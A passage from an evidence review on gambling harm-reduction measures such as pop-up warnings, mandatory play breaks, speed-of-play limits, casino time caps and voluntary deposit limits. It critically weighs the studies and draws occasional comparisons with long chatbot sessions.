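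If gambling followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.505 would mean that about 69 per cent of people who did not see the messages gambled more than the average person who did. In Caillon and colleagues' comparison group, sessions lasted 59 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 44 minutes, so an effect of this size on session length would shorten the average session by about 22 minutes. That would be a useful reduction, since the messages cost almost nothing.

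However, the studies' results varied widely. Bjørseth and colleagues estimated that 82 per cent of the variation in the behavioural results, and 73 per cent in the cognitive ones, came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average effect is a poor prediction for any particular message. The researchers found no difference between laboratory and real-world settings, but they had only four real-world results to compare with 17 from laboratories. They could not explain the rest of the variation either.

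The five studies with the largest effects all used messages about the player's own gambling. In one of them, which Harris and Griffiths also describe, 59 students set a spending limit before playing a simulated slot machine. About 90 per cent of those who were reminded when they reached their limit kept to it, compared with 43 per cent of those who got no reminder. Such a reminder helps people carry out a decision they have already made. It may help much less when someone has set no limit and badly wants to continue, like Allan Brooks during most of his three weeks with ChatGPT.

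The average also describes very short-term effects. Only two of the 18 studies followed participants after the session, one for a week and the other for two weeks. In seven studies, the comparison group saw a different pop-up, so the results do not cleanly separate the effect of the words from that of the interruption.

### Which beliefs the studies measured

The cognitive average is the closest this research comes to measuring belief change, but most of it covers other outcomes. Bjørseth and colleagues included enjoyment, craving, dissociation, how accurately people estimated the time and money they had spent, and recall of the message, though players can remember a message without believing it. Only two of the ten papers with cognitive results list mistaken beliefs among their measures.

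In one of those two studies, Cloutier and colleagues screened 768 students for the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence results that depend on chance, and recruited 40 of the highest scorers. The students played a video lottery machine in a simulated bar. Some saw messages correcting the illusion, and others saw only the word "Pause". According to Harris and Griffiths, the corrections reduced mistaken beliefs more than the pauses did, but the two groups gambled similarly.

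Floyd and colleagues, whose experiment is not in the meta-analysis, had 122 students play computer roulette, and some saw a warning every six spins. The students who saw warnings reported fewer irrational beliefs about gambling and had more money left at the end. But they had not bet significantly less often or taken significantly less risk, so it isn't clear how they kept more of their money. The experiment also had no group with pauses but no warnings, and the pauses may have produced some of the effect.

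Caillon and colleagues measured beliefs in more detail, and with people who were gambling their own money. They invited regular online gamblers to a hospital laboratory in Nantes to play on their favourite sites, and analysed the results of 58. For ethical reasons they did not recruit anyone with a severe gambling problem. Each participant saw four informative messages, four self-appraisal questions or four blank boxes. A 23-item questionnaire covered five kinds of belief:

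- that the player can influence chance results (the illusion of control);
- that the player can predict wins;
- that past wins and losses are reasons to keep playing;
- that gambling will make the player feel better;
- that the player is unable to stop.

Participants answered it before the session, straight afterwards and again by telephone 15 days later.

Immediately after the session, none of the five measures had changed more in the message groups than in the blank-box group. The one encouraging result at 15 days was among gamblers with some signs of a problem. Their illusion of control had fallen by 1.86 points if they saw informative messages and risen by 2.70 points if they saw blank boxes.

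The evidence that four short sentences produced a lasting change is weak. Only 16 people saw the informative messages, and not all of them were at risk. More than half of the gap came from the rise in the comparison group. The researchers also tested many outcomes, and one of the few other significant results was an unwelcome one in which self-appraisal questions were associated with a rise in what sports and horse-racing bettors expected gambling to do for them.

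Some evidence suggests that a message can weaken a mistaken belief about odds or control, though it is unclear whether such beliefs resemble delusions. Cloutier and colleagues' result also suggests that correcting a belief may not change what a person does.

### Messages shown to real customers

Field studies can follow people gambling at home, with their own money and nobody watching. Auer and colleagues had records of 400,000 randomly chosen win2day sessions from before the site introduced its pop-up message and 400,000 from afterwards. In each sample, only about 1% of sessions reached 1,000 consecutive slot games.

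Before the pop-up message was introduced, 5 of the 4,220 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended at exactly that point (0.12 per cent). Afterwards, 45 of 4,205 did (1.07 per cent). This was a ninefold increase, but players still carried on in about 99 per cent of the sessions that reached 1,000 games.

The researchers did not randomly assign players to the two conditions, but the message almost certainly caused the difference, because the number of sessions ending at each point between 990 and 1,010 games was similar before and after the change, except for a spike at exactly 1,000. The study doesn't show whether the players who stopped came back an hour later. It also doesn't count anyone who stopped because of the message but played for another ten minutes first.

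The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority ran a stronger test, with two randomised trials on commercial sites. The first covered 11,064 casino players for about eight weeks in 2020, and the second covered 3,089 sports bettors for about six weeks in 2022. In each trial, one group saw no messages, another saw the hourly reality check, which players had to dismiss before continuing, and a third saw advice on healthy gambling habits. In the casino trial, the fourth group saw a warning about high activity, while in the betting trial it saw a fortnightly statement of wins and losses.

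None of the messages significantly reduced the amount that players bet, the time they spent or the number of bets they placed. Players in the reality-check group bet more than those in the group without messages, by 4.5 per cent in the casino trial and 2.1 per cent in the betting trial, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The casino figures suggest that the reality check is unlikely to have cut average betting by more than about 3 per cent.

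The only significant difference was that casino players in the group with the high-activity warning bet 8.9 per cent more than those in the group without messages. The warning told players that they played more than average and offered a self-assessment test. This is weak evidence that warnings backfire, because with six comparisons there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant even if no message has any effect. When the authority compared the warning group with the reality-check group, the difference was only 4.4 per cent and no longer significant.

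The trials provide weaker evidence about the heaviest gamblers. Among the quarter of casino players who had bet the most beforehand, the reality-check group bet 9.7 per cent less than the group without messages, but the true effect could be anything from a cut of about 25 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent. The authority also removed the top 1 per cent of players by turnover to keep a few extreme cases from distorting the averages. This is statistically reasonable, but it excludes some of the people who most need the messages.

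Two features of the design may have hidden an effect. The analysis included everyone in each group, even people who never played for an hour and so never saw the reality check. Both sites had also been using a reality check before the trials began, so the first trial, for example, tested the effect of removing a familiar message rather than introducing a new one. Even so, a regulator deciding whether to require such a message needs to know its effect across all customers over several weeks, and the Danish trials are the best evidence available on that effect. They give little support to premise 2 for messages that people can dismiss.

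### Why a moderate effect can mean so few people

The field studies and the meta-analysis contradict each other less than they seem to. The win2day study is one of the 18 in the meta-analysis and has one of the five largest effects. It ranks that high because of how researchers convert a yes-or-no result, such as whether a session ended, to the same scale as a result in minutes or dollars.

Auer and Griffiths (2015) ran a follow-up on the same site, reported in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*. In September 2013 the site replaced its short message with a longer one, which added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise with time, and that a break often helps. Players stopped after the short message in 75 of 11,232 long sessions (0.67 per cent), and after the longer one in 169 of 11,878 (1.42 per cent).

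To convert these shares, researchers first calculate the odds of stopping under each condition, which are the number of sessions that ended divided by the number that continued. They then divide one condition's odds by the other's to get the odds ratio, and apply this formula:

d = ln(odds ratio) ÷ 1.81

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and d is almost identical to g in large samples. The formula uses only the ratio between the odds, so a change from very rare to slightly less rare can count as a large effect. The last row of the table is an invented case with the same odds ratio as the second row.

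| Comparison | Stopped before (%) | Stopped after (%) | Extra sessions ended per 1,000 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message, then the short message | 0.12 | 1.07 | 9.5 | 1.22 |
| Short message, then the longer one | 0.67 | 1.42 | 7.6 | 0.42 |
| Invented case in which half would stop anyway | 50 | 68 | 180 | 0.42 |

An effect size (d) of 0.42 can thus mean that a message ends 180 extra sessions in every thousand, or that it ends fewer than eight. The number of people who stop is much more informative than d for someone deciding whether to require a message.

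The same figures help explain the Danish result. Only about one win2day session in a hundred was long enough to trigger the message, and the message ended about one in a hundred of those. It therefore stopped roughly one session in 10,000, far too few to show up in the average betting of a few thousand people.

Laboratory conditions probably widen the gap as well. Galipeau and colleagues note that participants usually bet virtual credits or money the researchers gave them, so they can't lose more than they can afford and have little hope of a big win. They may also gamble less because they guess that the researchers want them to. Customers at home have no researchers to please and may be trying to win back money they need for rent.

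### Wording, repetition and habituation

In the follow-up on win2day, a new, longer message had twice the effect of the old one. Auer and Griffiths credit its content, though they acknowledge that they can't tell which sentence mattered or whether the extra length did. Novelty may also explain the difference, because the old message had been in use since 2011. That message ended 1.07 per cent of long sessions in the first study, whose sessions date from no later than 2012, but only 0.67 per cent by the summer of 2013.

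That drop is probably too large to be chance, and it fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message the more often they see it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the site's customers may also have changed over that period. Still, if a message loses a third of its effect within about two years, some of any replacement's advantage will come from its novelty and may not last.

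Individual players were inconsistent too, often ignoring a message that stopped them in another session. Of the 71 players who stopped at the short message, 59 ignored it in at least one other session. Of the 139 who stopped at the longer message, 98 did the same.

Caillon and colleagues timed how long participants left each pop-up box on the screen. Participants left blank boxes up for 6.5 seconds the first time but only 3.8 seconds by the fourth. They left boxes with text up for about eight seconds even the fourth time, perhaps because each message was different. Galipeau and colleagues recommend rotating several messages and replacing the whole set from time to time to keep people's attention.

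Keeping a box open does not guarantee that gamblers will absorb its message. After the session, 77 per cent of participants shown self-appraisal questions could recall at least one, compared with 35 per cent of those shown informative statements. Few in either group could recall a second. Of those shown either kind of message, 83 per cent felt that the messages had little or no effect on their gambling, and just over half found them disturbing. Both proportions were higher among at-risk gamblers. Several participants associated the boxes with pop-up advertisements, which most people have learned to close without reading.

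No particular wording is known to reduce gambling reliably. Riley and colleagues judged the evidence on generic pop-ups to be mixed, and one study in their review linked negative and self-evaluative messages to more gambling. In the preprint *Information is not enough*, 40 online gamblers saw pop-ups stating the percentage of their money they had lost on a virtual slot machine, and their gambling did not change.

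Messages may also affect winning and losing players differently, but experiments disagree on which group responds. Harris and Griffiths describe one in which 30 gamblers bet tokens on a simulated coin toss and then saw a message asking whether they were in control of their risk-taking. The gamblers slowed down when losing but not when winning, and their bets kept growing either way. In an experiment that Riley and colleagues review, warnings restrained players who were winning but not those who were losing.

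### Industry involvement and missing studies

Researchers who want to test messages on real customers usually need a gambling company's cooperation, which gives the company some influence. Galipeau and colleagues cite a study in which a venue owner asked the researchers to show their message for 10 seconds once an hour instead of 15 seconds four times an hour. They also suggest that researchers may censor themselves to protect their future access.

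The win2day research had close ties to the industry. Malischnig, who worked for the operator that supplied the data, had the idea for the first study, and Auer, a specialist in responsible-gambling software, was a director of the company neccton. In both papers, the researchers declared no competing interests. Griffiths, who co-wrote both, also co-wrote the meta-analysis, whose disclosure statement lists his consulting for gaming companies. Caillon and colleagues disclose that their hospital received donations from two French gambling operators.

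An operator has reason to welcome evidence that a message with a "continue" button is enough, because the alternatives would cost it more revenue. But there is no sign that anyone altered the win2day figures, and Auer and Griffiths state plainly that the messages affect only a small number of gamblers. Any bias is more likely to affect which studies companies permit and which result researchers emphasise, since "nine times more" and "one in a hundred" both describe the same data.

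Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which makes the average of the published ones too high. Bjørseth and colleagues looked for this publication bias by checking whether results were spread evenly around the average. They found a gap where studies with *larger* effects should have been, so the standard correction raised the estimates to 0.616 for behaviour and 0.578 for cognitions.

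The correction is not enough to conclude that pop-ups work better than the published studies suggest. It assumes that missing studies cause an uneven spread of results, but differences between studies as large as these can also cause one. Bjørseth and colleagues also had to leave out seven studies that did not report enough data, and those may not have been typical.

Galipeau and colleagues designed their trial to deal with several of these problems. In 2024, they recruited 80 regular players of gambling machines and had them play in a laboratory set up as a bar, with real machines and a jackpot like those in local venues. Participants believed they were risking their own money and learned only afterwards that the researchers would refund any losses. Half saw prevention messages on a fixed schedule, and the other half saw none. The results were due in 2026 but do not seem to have appeared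 yet.

Even this trial may not settle the question. The researchers chose its size by assuming that the corrected estimates of about 0.6 were right. If they are, the trial has roughly a three in four chance of detecting the effect. The researchers calculated that a trial would need 788 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

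## Forced breaks, time caps and slower play in gambling

The Danish casino players could close the hourly message and carry on betting. Gamblers can't dismiss forced breaks, session caps or limits on the speed of play, so the evidence for premise 2 should be stronger here than it was for pop-ups, and in the short term it is. Gamblers stay away longer after longer breaks, and an hour-long break after repeated deposits keeps many of them from betting again that day. But the one field study of breaks that compared spending several weeks later found no difference.

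### The Norwegian experiment

Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian state's gambling company, interrupts its online customers with a forced break after about an hour of continuous play. In early 2020 the break lasted 90 seconds. Players saw an explanation and a countdown, and could not avoid the break by opening a second window. For five weeks that spring, the company let researchers vary the break's length. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 21,129 players and 156,989 breaks.

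The researchers randomly assigned about 60 per cent of players to keep the existing break, in case longer ones had unforeseen effects, and divided the rest among seven groups. Six of these groups had a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, with or without a statement of how much the player had bet, won and lost that day. The seventh had a 90-second break with the statement but no clock, so players did not know how long it would last. The message in all seven groups also had a log-out button, which the existing message lacked.

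The researchers measured how long players took to bet again after the break ended. They also compared how much players bet in the hour before the break and in the hour after they returned. The table gives the results for the groups that did not see the statement.

| Break | Median time from end of break to next bet (minutes) | A quarter of returns took at least (minutes) | Median change in money bet (%) |
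|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, existing message | 0.5 | 2.2 | −20.4 |
| 90 seconds, with log-out button | 0.6 | 3.0 | −19.2 |
| 5 minutes, with log-out button | 1.6 | 9.1 | −19.1 |
| 15 minutes, with log-out button | 6.5 | 39.9 | −17.3 |

After half of the 15-minute breaks, players were betting again within six and a half minutes of being allowed to. After a quarter of them, players stayed away for at least another 40 minutes. A regression on the logarithm of the return time, which reduces the influence of a few very long absences, suggests that players took about 2.8 times as long to return after a 5-minute break as after a 90-second one, and about nine times as long after a 15-minute break. But fewer than one break in a hundred led to an absence of more than 24 hours.

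These figures count each break separately. A quarter of the players had only one break in the five weeks, another quarter had eight or more, and one player had 306, so the medians mostly describe frequent players. That is acceptable when the aim is to protect them.

The length of the break made no clear difference to how much players bet once they returned. The median amount bet fell by about a fifth in every group, but this doesn't show that breaks reduce betting. All the players had just gambled for an hour without stopping, and a lighter hour tends to follow an unusually heavy one even without a break (regression to the mean). The amount bet also partly reflects how long the next session lasted, since someone who quits after ten minutes bets little in the following hour, but the study does not report session length.

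The statement of wins and losses had no significant effect on return times. The log-out button lengthened them by 24 per cent and removing the clock by 66 per cent, perhaps because players who didn't know when they could resume went to do something else. These increases amounted to seconds, because the return times they apply to were about half a minute.

### Why a later return need not mean less gambling

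Longer breaks may make players finish later without reducing how long they gamble. Suppose a player starts at eight in the evening and takes the median time to return after each break. If he always stops at midnight, he would gamble for 234 minutes with 90-second breaks and 180 minutes with 15-minute breaks. If he instead stops after three hours of play, the longer breaks only make him finish 39 minutes later.

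The same is true of people who stop when their money runs out. Norsk Tipping limits each player's losses on its online casino, bingo and scratch cards to 10,000 kroner (about $1,000) a month. The heaviest players tend to reach this limit early in the month, which the researchers think is why the number of breaks jumped on 1 May. For someone who reaches the limit every month, a longer break may only postpone the loss.

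The researchers did not report a comparison of each group's total betting over the five weeks, which would have come closer to settling the matter. The number of breaks is a rough substitute, because each break follows an hour of play. The two groups with 15-minute breaks had 11 per cent fewer breaks than the two matching groups with 90-second breaks. However, the players who kept the existing 90-second break seem to have had fewer breaks per person than either of those pairs, so a difference of this size may only reflect which players happened to be in each group. Every group had some kind of break, so the experiment can't show what happens without one.

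### Who cooled off, and for how long

Supporters hope that forced breaks, like pop-ups, will interrupt players' absorption in the game and let them cool off. Harris and Griffiths trace the idea to theories that the excitement of gambling narrows a person's attention and offers an escape from distress.

*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) uses the same experiment to examine who responded most and whether the response lasted. It covers 12,510 players who had at least one break in the month before the experiment and at least one during it. It splits them into a hurried half, who before the experiment typically returned about ten seconds after a break, and an unhurried half, who typically took 84 seconds.

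Return times might have changed that spring without any experiment, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, with return times on a logarithmic scale:

effect of longer break = (change in return time with the longer break) − (change in return time with the existing break)

By this measure, 15-minute breaks raised hurried players' return times by 1,863 per cent and unhurried players' by 966 per cent. This surprised the researchers, who had expected hurried players to be more eager to get back. The result is less surprising in minutes, because hurried players still came back sooner. Applied to the earlier medians, the percentages take hurried players from ten seconds to a little over three minutes, and unhurried players from 84 seconds to about 15 minutes.

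Players who logged out during a break generally stayed away longest, while those who waited for it to end came back soonest. This does not prove that logging out helps, because players who logged out may already have decided to stop. But break lengths were assigned at random, and more players logged out during longer breaks, so the extra waiting time probably led some of them to leave.

Most of the effect disappeared when the 90-second break returned. Only players who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks still took significantly longer to resume play than before the experiment. The increase was 66 per cent for hurried players, or about seven seconds for a typical one, and 60 per cent for the others. The researchers suggest that a month was too short for people to form a new habit, such as going for a walk when the game stops. Norsk Tipping made the 15-minute break its standard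 in 2021, according to the *Research review* by IAGR, the international association of gambling regulators.

### Comparing a break with no break

In an earlier Norwegian study, *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling*, Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2019) tried to compare a break with no break. They analysed 218,523 sessions by 7,190 people on video lottery terminals, which are similar to slot machines. These terminals also stopped for 90 seconds after an hour of play. Because this happened to everyone who played that long, the researchers matched the interrupted sessions with similar ones that had ended just short of the hour. The break had no significant effect on the length of the next session or the money staked in it, but the interrupted players spent more than the others over the following 24 hours.

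This comparison is biased against the break. A player who leaves after 58 minutes has chosen to stop, but one stopped by the machine at 60 minutes might have played for another two hours. The second player was probably going to gamble more that day anyway, and Auer and colleagues give a similar explanation. The higher spending is therefore weak evidence that breaks backfire, and the lack of benefit is only slightly better evidence that they don't help. Hopfgartner and colleagues wrote in two later papers that the study found higher stakes and longer sessions straight after the break, but the study's abstract reports no significant effect on either.

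A much longer break had a larger effect in Britain. On 20 August 2021, the online casino company Skillonnet began blocking customers from depositing or betting for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a calendar day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared 27 days under the new rule with 27 days before it. Over the two periods, 2,021 players made ten or more deposits in a day, a total of 2,994 times.

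| What players did after the tenth deposit | Before the rule (%) | Under the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited again the same day | 73 | 32 |
| Bet again the same day | 99.9 | 55 |
| Deposited the next day | 58 | 59 |
| Bet the next day | 66 | 71 |

The researchers did not assign players at random, but the break almost certainly caused most of the change on the day itself. Players' age, sex and earlier deposits that day were similar in the two periods, and behaviour changed as soon as the rule began. On the rule's first full day, 22 of the 76 players who made a tenth deposit went on to make another, compared with 39 of 56 on the first day of the earlier period.

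The same-day figures still overstate the break's effect. The day ended at midnight, so a player stopped at 11:30 pm counted as having quit for the day even if he was back an hour later. Players had also just deposited money that they could not yet bet, and some may have bet it the next day instead. That would explain why the share of players betting the next day rose significantly, from 66 to 71 per cent, while the share making deposits hardly changed. The study does not show how much players bet over the two days combined, so we cannot tell whether the break prevented betting or only delayed it.

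To look for a lasting effect, Auer and Griffiths also compared the 333 players who had a break in the first week of the rule with 301 who had made ten deposits in a day in the first week of the earlier period. About three weeks later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they deposited or bet, or in how long they played. Fewer than half of each group were still betting by then, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives no reason to think there was a large one.

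### Stopping people for what they do

The British break seems to have stopped far more people than the Norwegian ones did, and the obvious reason is that it was longer. The trigger may matter too. A time-based break stops everyone who plays for an hour, including people who are betting small amounts and about to finish, whereas a break after ten deposits in a day stops people who keep adding money, which researchers have used as a sign of chasing losses. Before the rule, nearly three-quarters of the people who made ten deposits went on to make another that day, so a break could prevent a lot of further gambling. Players may also find it harder to dismiss a break as arbitrary when their own repeated deposits triggered it.

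A trigger of this kind also does not interrupt most customers. Skillonnet's rule applied about 57 times a day across several casino sites, compared with about 4,500 breaks a day at Norsk Tipping, though the two companies' numbers of customers may differ greatly. Nobody has separated the effect of the trigger from that of the break's length, for example by imposing a 60-minute break after an hour of ordinary play. The British break may therefore have worked entirely because it was long.

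Auer and Griffiths co-wrote all four papers. They also studied win2day's pop-ups and have ties to the gambling industry. Each paper relies on one gambling company's records. Several results are unfavorable to breaks, but a replication by another team would be valuable.

### Whether breaks increase craving

A break could also make people want to gamble more. Harris and Griffiths cite McConaghy's behaviour completion model, in which interrupting a driven, habitual act creates tension that lasts until the person completes it. On this view, a break without a message or other support might do harm.

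Blaszczynski and colleagues tested whether breaks increase craving, in an experiment described by Hopfgartner and colleagues. After playing simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, 141 university students had no break, a 3-minute break or an 8-minute break, then answered a questionnaire on craving. Students reported more craving after a 3-minute break than after no break, and the most after an 8-minute break. The breaks made no significant difference to dissociation, the absorbed state that they are supposed to end.

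The students were not betting real money, and 15 minutes of a simulated game may be too short for anyone to become deeply absorbed. The experiment also measured what people said they wanted rather than what they did. If longer breaks made real gamblers crave the game more, they would probably return sooner and bet more. But in the Norwegian experiment, players returned later after longer breaks and bet about as much as after short ones. Nobody asked them about craving, so they may have felt it without acting on it.

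Much longer breaks may reduce craving instead. Riley and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which at-risk online gamblers excluded themselves from gambling sites for seven days and could not shorten the period. Their craving fell, but their gambling habits did not change in the short term. An eight-minute break may give people time to notice the urge to gamble but not enough time for it to pass.

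In a second laboratory study, *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour* (Parke, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019), 74 people who regularly played gambling machines played a fast card game with real money. One group played without interruption, a second had a 3-minute break, and a third was interrupted by a task that required them to watch for stop signals and hold back their responses. During a long run of losses, both interrupted groups took more time between bets than the first group, and the group given the task slowed down the most. But neither interruption had a significant overall effect on how long people kept playing.

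### Slower play

Speed affects a gambler's losses in a simple way. On average,

loss per hour = bets per hour × average stake × house edge

where the house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps in the long run. With £1 spins and a 5 per cent edge, someone who spins every 2.5 seconds places 1,440 bets an hour and loses £72. At one spin every five seconds she loses £36, unless she raises her stake. She can also undo the saving by playing for twice as long.

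Faster play may also weaken self-control. *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal, and Dissociative Experience* reports an experiment in which 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems played a simulated slot machine at five speeds. On some spins they had to hold back from pressing the button, which they found harder as the game got faster. The most excited players did worst at high speeds, while those who felt most detached from their surroundings did worst at low speeds. However, the slow games also took longer, so the detachment may have come from the time spent playing.

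The review *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* concludes from a small body of research that people enjoy fast games more, place more bets on them and find them harder to stop. This seems especially true of people with gambling problems. Slowing games down has reduced risk-taking in some experiments but not in others, and the review warns that players might compensate by betting more each time or playing two games at once.

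The effect of a speed limit also depends on how fast a person would otherwise play. *An initial investigation of individual rate of play preferences* estimated the preferred speeds of 72 men who gambled regularly. These ranged from under half a second to more than seven seconds per game. Men with more severe gambling problems did not prefer faster games. The men gambled less riskily on machines slower than their preferred speed and more riskily on faster ones. A minimum of 2.5 seconds per game would therefore restrain some heavy gamblers and have no effect on others.

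Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues ran the clearest test of a slower game in *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game* (2022). They gave 1,002 British adults with experience of online roulette £4 each to bet on a commercial version of the game, with a maximum stake of £2. Participants who were limited to one spin every 60 seconds gambled less money overall, because they made fewer spins and did not increase their bets enough to make up for it. But they also spent more time gambling, as Riley and colleagues note.

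This is more encouraging if the harm comes from losing money than if it comes from the hours spent playing. Slowing a chatbot's replies could likewise reduce the number of exchanges but keep a sleepless user up later. Participants in the roulette experiment also played only a single session, with a few pounds that the researchers had given them, so the study can't show whether slower games reduce gambling over months.

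### Britain's speed limits

Since October 2021, British rules have required at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one online slots game and the next. They also banned features that let players speed up the game or leave it to spin automatically, and required operators to show players their net winnings or losses and the time they had spent playing. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compares the six months before the rules with the six months after, using data on more than 430 million sessions from a sample of companies.

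The regulator concludes that play became less intense. The share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8 to 6.9 per cent, and the share of active accounts losing more than £1,000 a month fell from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent. The share of spins costing more than £2 fell from 3.9 to 3.3 per cent, so players do not seem to have made up for slower games with larger bets.

But the number of sessions grew from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month. If existing players had changed nothing and all the extra sessions had been short, the share of long ones would still have fallen to about 6.5 per cent. It fell by less than that, and the Gambling Commission reports that the number of sessions lasting more than an hour rose by about 6 per cent. Total spins also rose, from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion, as did the companies' revenue from slots. The average session shrank from roughly 180 spins to 155,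 which could mean that players became more restrained or that more casual players arrived.

Even a clear fall would have been hard to attribute to the speed limit. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that many people already played more slowly than one spin every 2.5 seconds, that companies had made some of the changes voluntarily before the deadline, and that some had introduced their own maximum stakes. The pandemic was also changing people's habits. The assessment has no usable measure of whether problem gambling fell, because the national health survey changed its method between 2018 and 2021. Players' ability to stick to their intended playing time did not change significantly.

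Companies may not have followed all the rules either. One rule forbids games to celebrate a payout smaller than the stake, since the player has lost money. Myles, Bennett and Newall (2026), in *Cue the sad trombone*, played 26 popular slots in early 2024 and found that 17 of them used sounds associated with winning after such losses. They did not test whether games obeyed the speed limit, which is easier to define and check. But their finding is another reason not to treat the figures from before and after October 2021 as a test of the rules as written.

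On 17 January 2025 Britain introduced a five-second minimum per round for other online casino games, such as roulette and blackjack, but not for poker between players. The Gambling Commission explains in *Regulatory decisions* that these games are usually slower than slots but cost players more, at £1.12 a minute compared with about 32p. Some respondents to its consultation, particularly academics, thought five seconds was too short, and the alternatives suggested were 60, 72 and 144 seconds. The Commission replied that much slower games might reduce everyone's enjoyment and drive players to other products.

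The average game already lasted more than five seconds, so the new limit affects only the fastest play. It allows 12 games a minute, compared with one in the slowed roulette that Newall and colleagues tested. Their experiment supports a far stricter rule than Britain's.

### Time caps at casinos

Few gambling venues limit the total time a customer may play, and those that do have set very high limits. *Play Periods* (2018), an internal policy of the Australian casino company Crown, required customers to leave for a day only after 24 hours of continuous play. For members of Crown's loyalty programme, *Play Periods* (2020) reduced this to 18 hours without appropriate breaks.

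The limits are now stricter. According to the Premier of Victoria's *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm*, the Melbourne casino must enforce a 15-minute break after three hours of continuous gambling and a day's break after 12 hours in any 24. Machine users must also set their own limits on time and losses, and cannot use the machines for either 24 hours or seven days after reaching one. Crown Melbourne's *What is Crown PlaySafe?* adds a cap of 36 hours a week. At Crown Perth, a longer break begins after 28 hours a week on machines, according to *Crown PlaySafe Tools*. The 36-hour cap would still have allowed Allan Brooks 108 hours with ChatGPT over his three weeks.

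No published study seems to have measured how these caps affect gambling. SoloAzar's *Crown Melbourne Censured for Breaching Mandatory Gambling Harm Prevention Rules* (2025) reports that the state regulator reprimanded the casino after dozens of customers exceeded their limits on time or spending. Any future evaluation would have to separate the effect of the caps from that of such lapses in enforcement.

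There is also little research to help regulators decide where to set a cap. Salmon, Puranik and colleagues (2025) note that few studies have used account records to test the common assumption that long, unbroken play is a sign of harm. An Australian research summary, The Drop's *What characteristics of pokies are associated with higher risk gambling?*, lists forced breaks and caps on daily or weekly hours as subjects for future research.

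Closing the machines overnight is a related measure that stops everyone in a venue at once. GambleAware NSW's *Shutdown periods for electronic gaming machines* concludes that a late-night shutdown is more likely to affect problem gamblers than other players. It draws on earlier literature, group discussions, 24 interviews with gamblers at moderate or high risk, and a survey of 312 players. The conclusion is plausible, since people still gambling in the small hours are unlikely to be typical customers. But it rests largely on what players say about a shutdown, and the Norwegian and British results suggest also measuring what they do the next day.

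## Who uses limits and who gets round them

The Skillonnet records show that a 60-minute break kept many people from betting with the company again that day, but not whether they bet with another company. Premise 3, that people do not simply ignore or evade pacing tools, fails for voluntary limits, which only about one gambler in a hundred adopts. Compulsory limits reach many more people, and a fair number comply, but those who most want to continue can often get round them. The best-known studies of national limits on children's gaming found little or no benefit, although they are weaker evidence than their headline results suggest.

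### Few people set themselves a limit

Many gambling sites let customers cap their deposits. In one study that Riley and colleagues review, 1.31 per cent of almost 50,000 gamblers did so. Reminders help a little. In a study of around 25,000 customers of Australian sports and racing betting sites, Heirene and Gainsbury sent some of them messages about deposit limits by email or account notification. Of those who received a message, 0.71 per cent set a limit, compared with 0.08 per cent of a control group. That is about nine times the control group's rate, but only one extra limit for about every 160 people messaged.

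Most gamblers in another survey knew about the tools and still did not use them, so lack of awareness does not explain these figures. Riley and colleagues conclude that uptake is low partly because people think the tools are for gamblers who are already in trouble. Someone who thinks his gambling is under control sees no need for a limit, and setting one may feel like admitting to a problem.

The same reasoning probably applies to a person who thinks he has made a great discovery. Allan Brooks did not see his fourteen-hour days as a symptom. But he had doubts, and he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. He might have accepted a limit at one of those moments, even though he would never have looked for one in a settings menu.

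It isn't clear whether the few people who use voluntary tools are the ones who need them. In the survey, most users were at risk of gambling problems. But elsewhere in the review, Riley and colleagues write that people who sign up for feedback on their gambling tend to be low-risk gamblers who already play safely. Different tools may attract different people. In one study of a feedback tool, users who screened positive for a gambling problem were also more likely than others to cancel it.

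An operator can avoid relying on users to ask for help by choosing whom to contact. Jonson and colleagues took a random sample from the top 5 per cent of spenders at a Norwegian gambling company and randomly assigned them to receive feedback by telephone, feedback by letter or no contact. Those who received feedback cut their gambling more than those who were not contacted, over both three months and a year.

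### Why limit-setters seem to do so well

In the study of almost 50,000 gamblers, heavy players who set a deposit limit reduced their spending more than those who did not. But some of the limit-setters had probably already decided to cut down, or had just had an unusually expensive month. The records also come from gambling companies, which can't see what their customers do elsewhere, so a customer who moved half his betting to a competitor would appear to have halved his gambling.

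Customers who set limits also differ from others before they set one. Auer and Griffiths could predict from account records who would set a limit. These records included how much people bet, whether they had raised their limits before, and whether the company had told them they had reached 80 per cent of their loss limit.

A fairer test compares everyone a company encourages to set a limit with everyone it does not, whether or not they set one. Ivanova and colleagues did this with online gamblers, prompting some before registration, just after it or after their first deposit. The prompted gamblers were more likely than the control group to set limits, but they did not gamble less.

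This result suggests that much of the apparent benefit comes from the kind of person who sets a limit. Limits may still help, because the effect on a whole group may be too small to detect. If prompts persuaded an extra five people in a hundred to set a limit, and each then halved their gambling, the group's total would fall by only 2.5 per cent. The large differences between gamblers could easily hide a fall that small.

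People also break the limits they set, especially if they have gambling problems. Rodda and colleagues tested a brief intervention to help gamblers in venues keep to their own spending limits. Those who received it intended to spend less over the next 30 days than they had over the previous 30, but both they and the control group exceeded their limits.

### People who break their own bans

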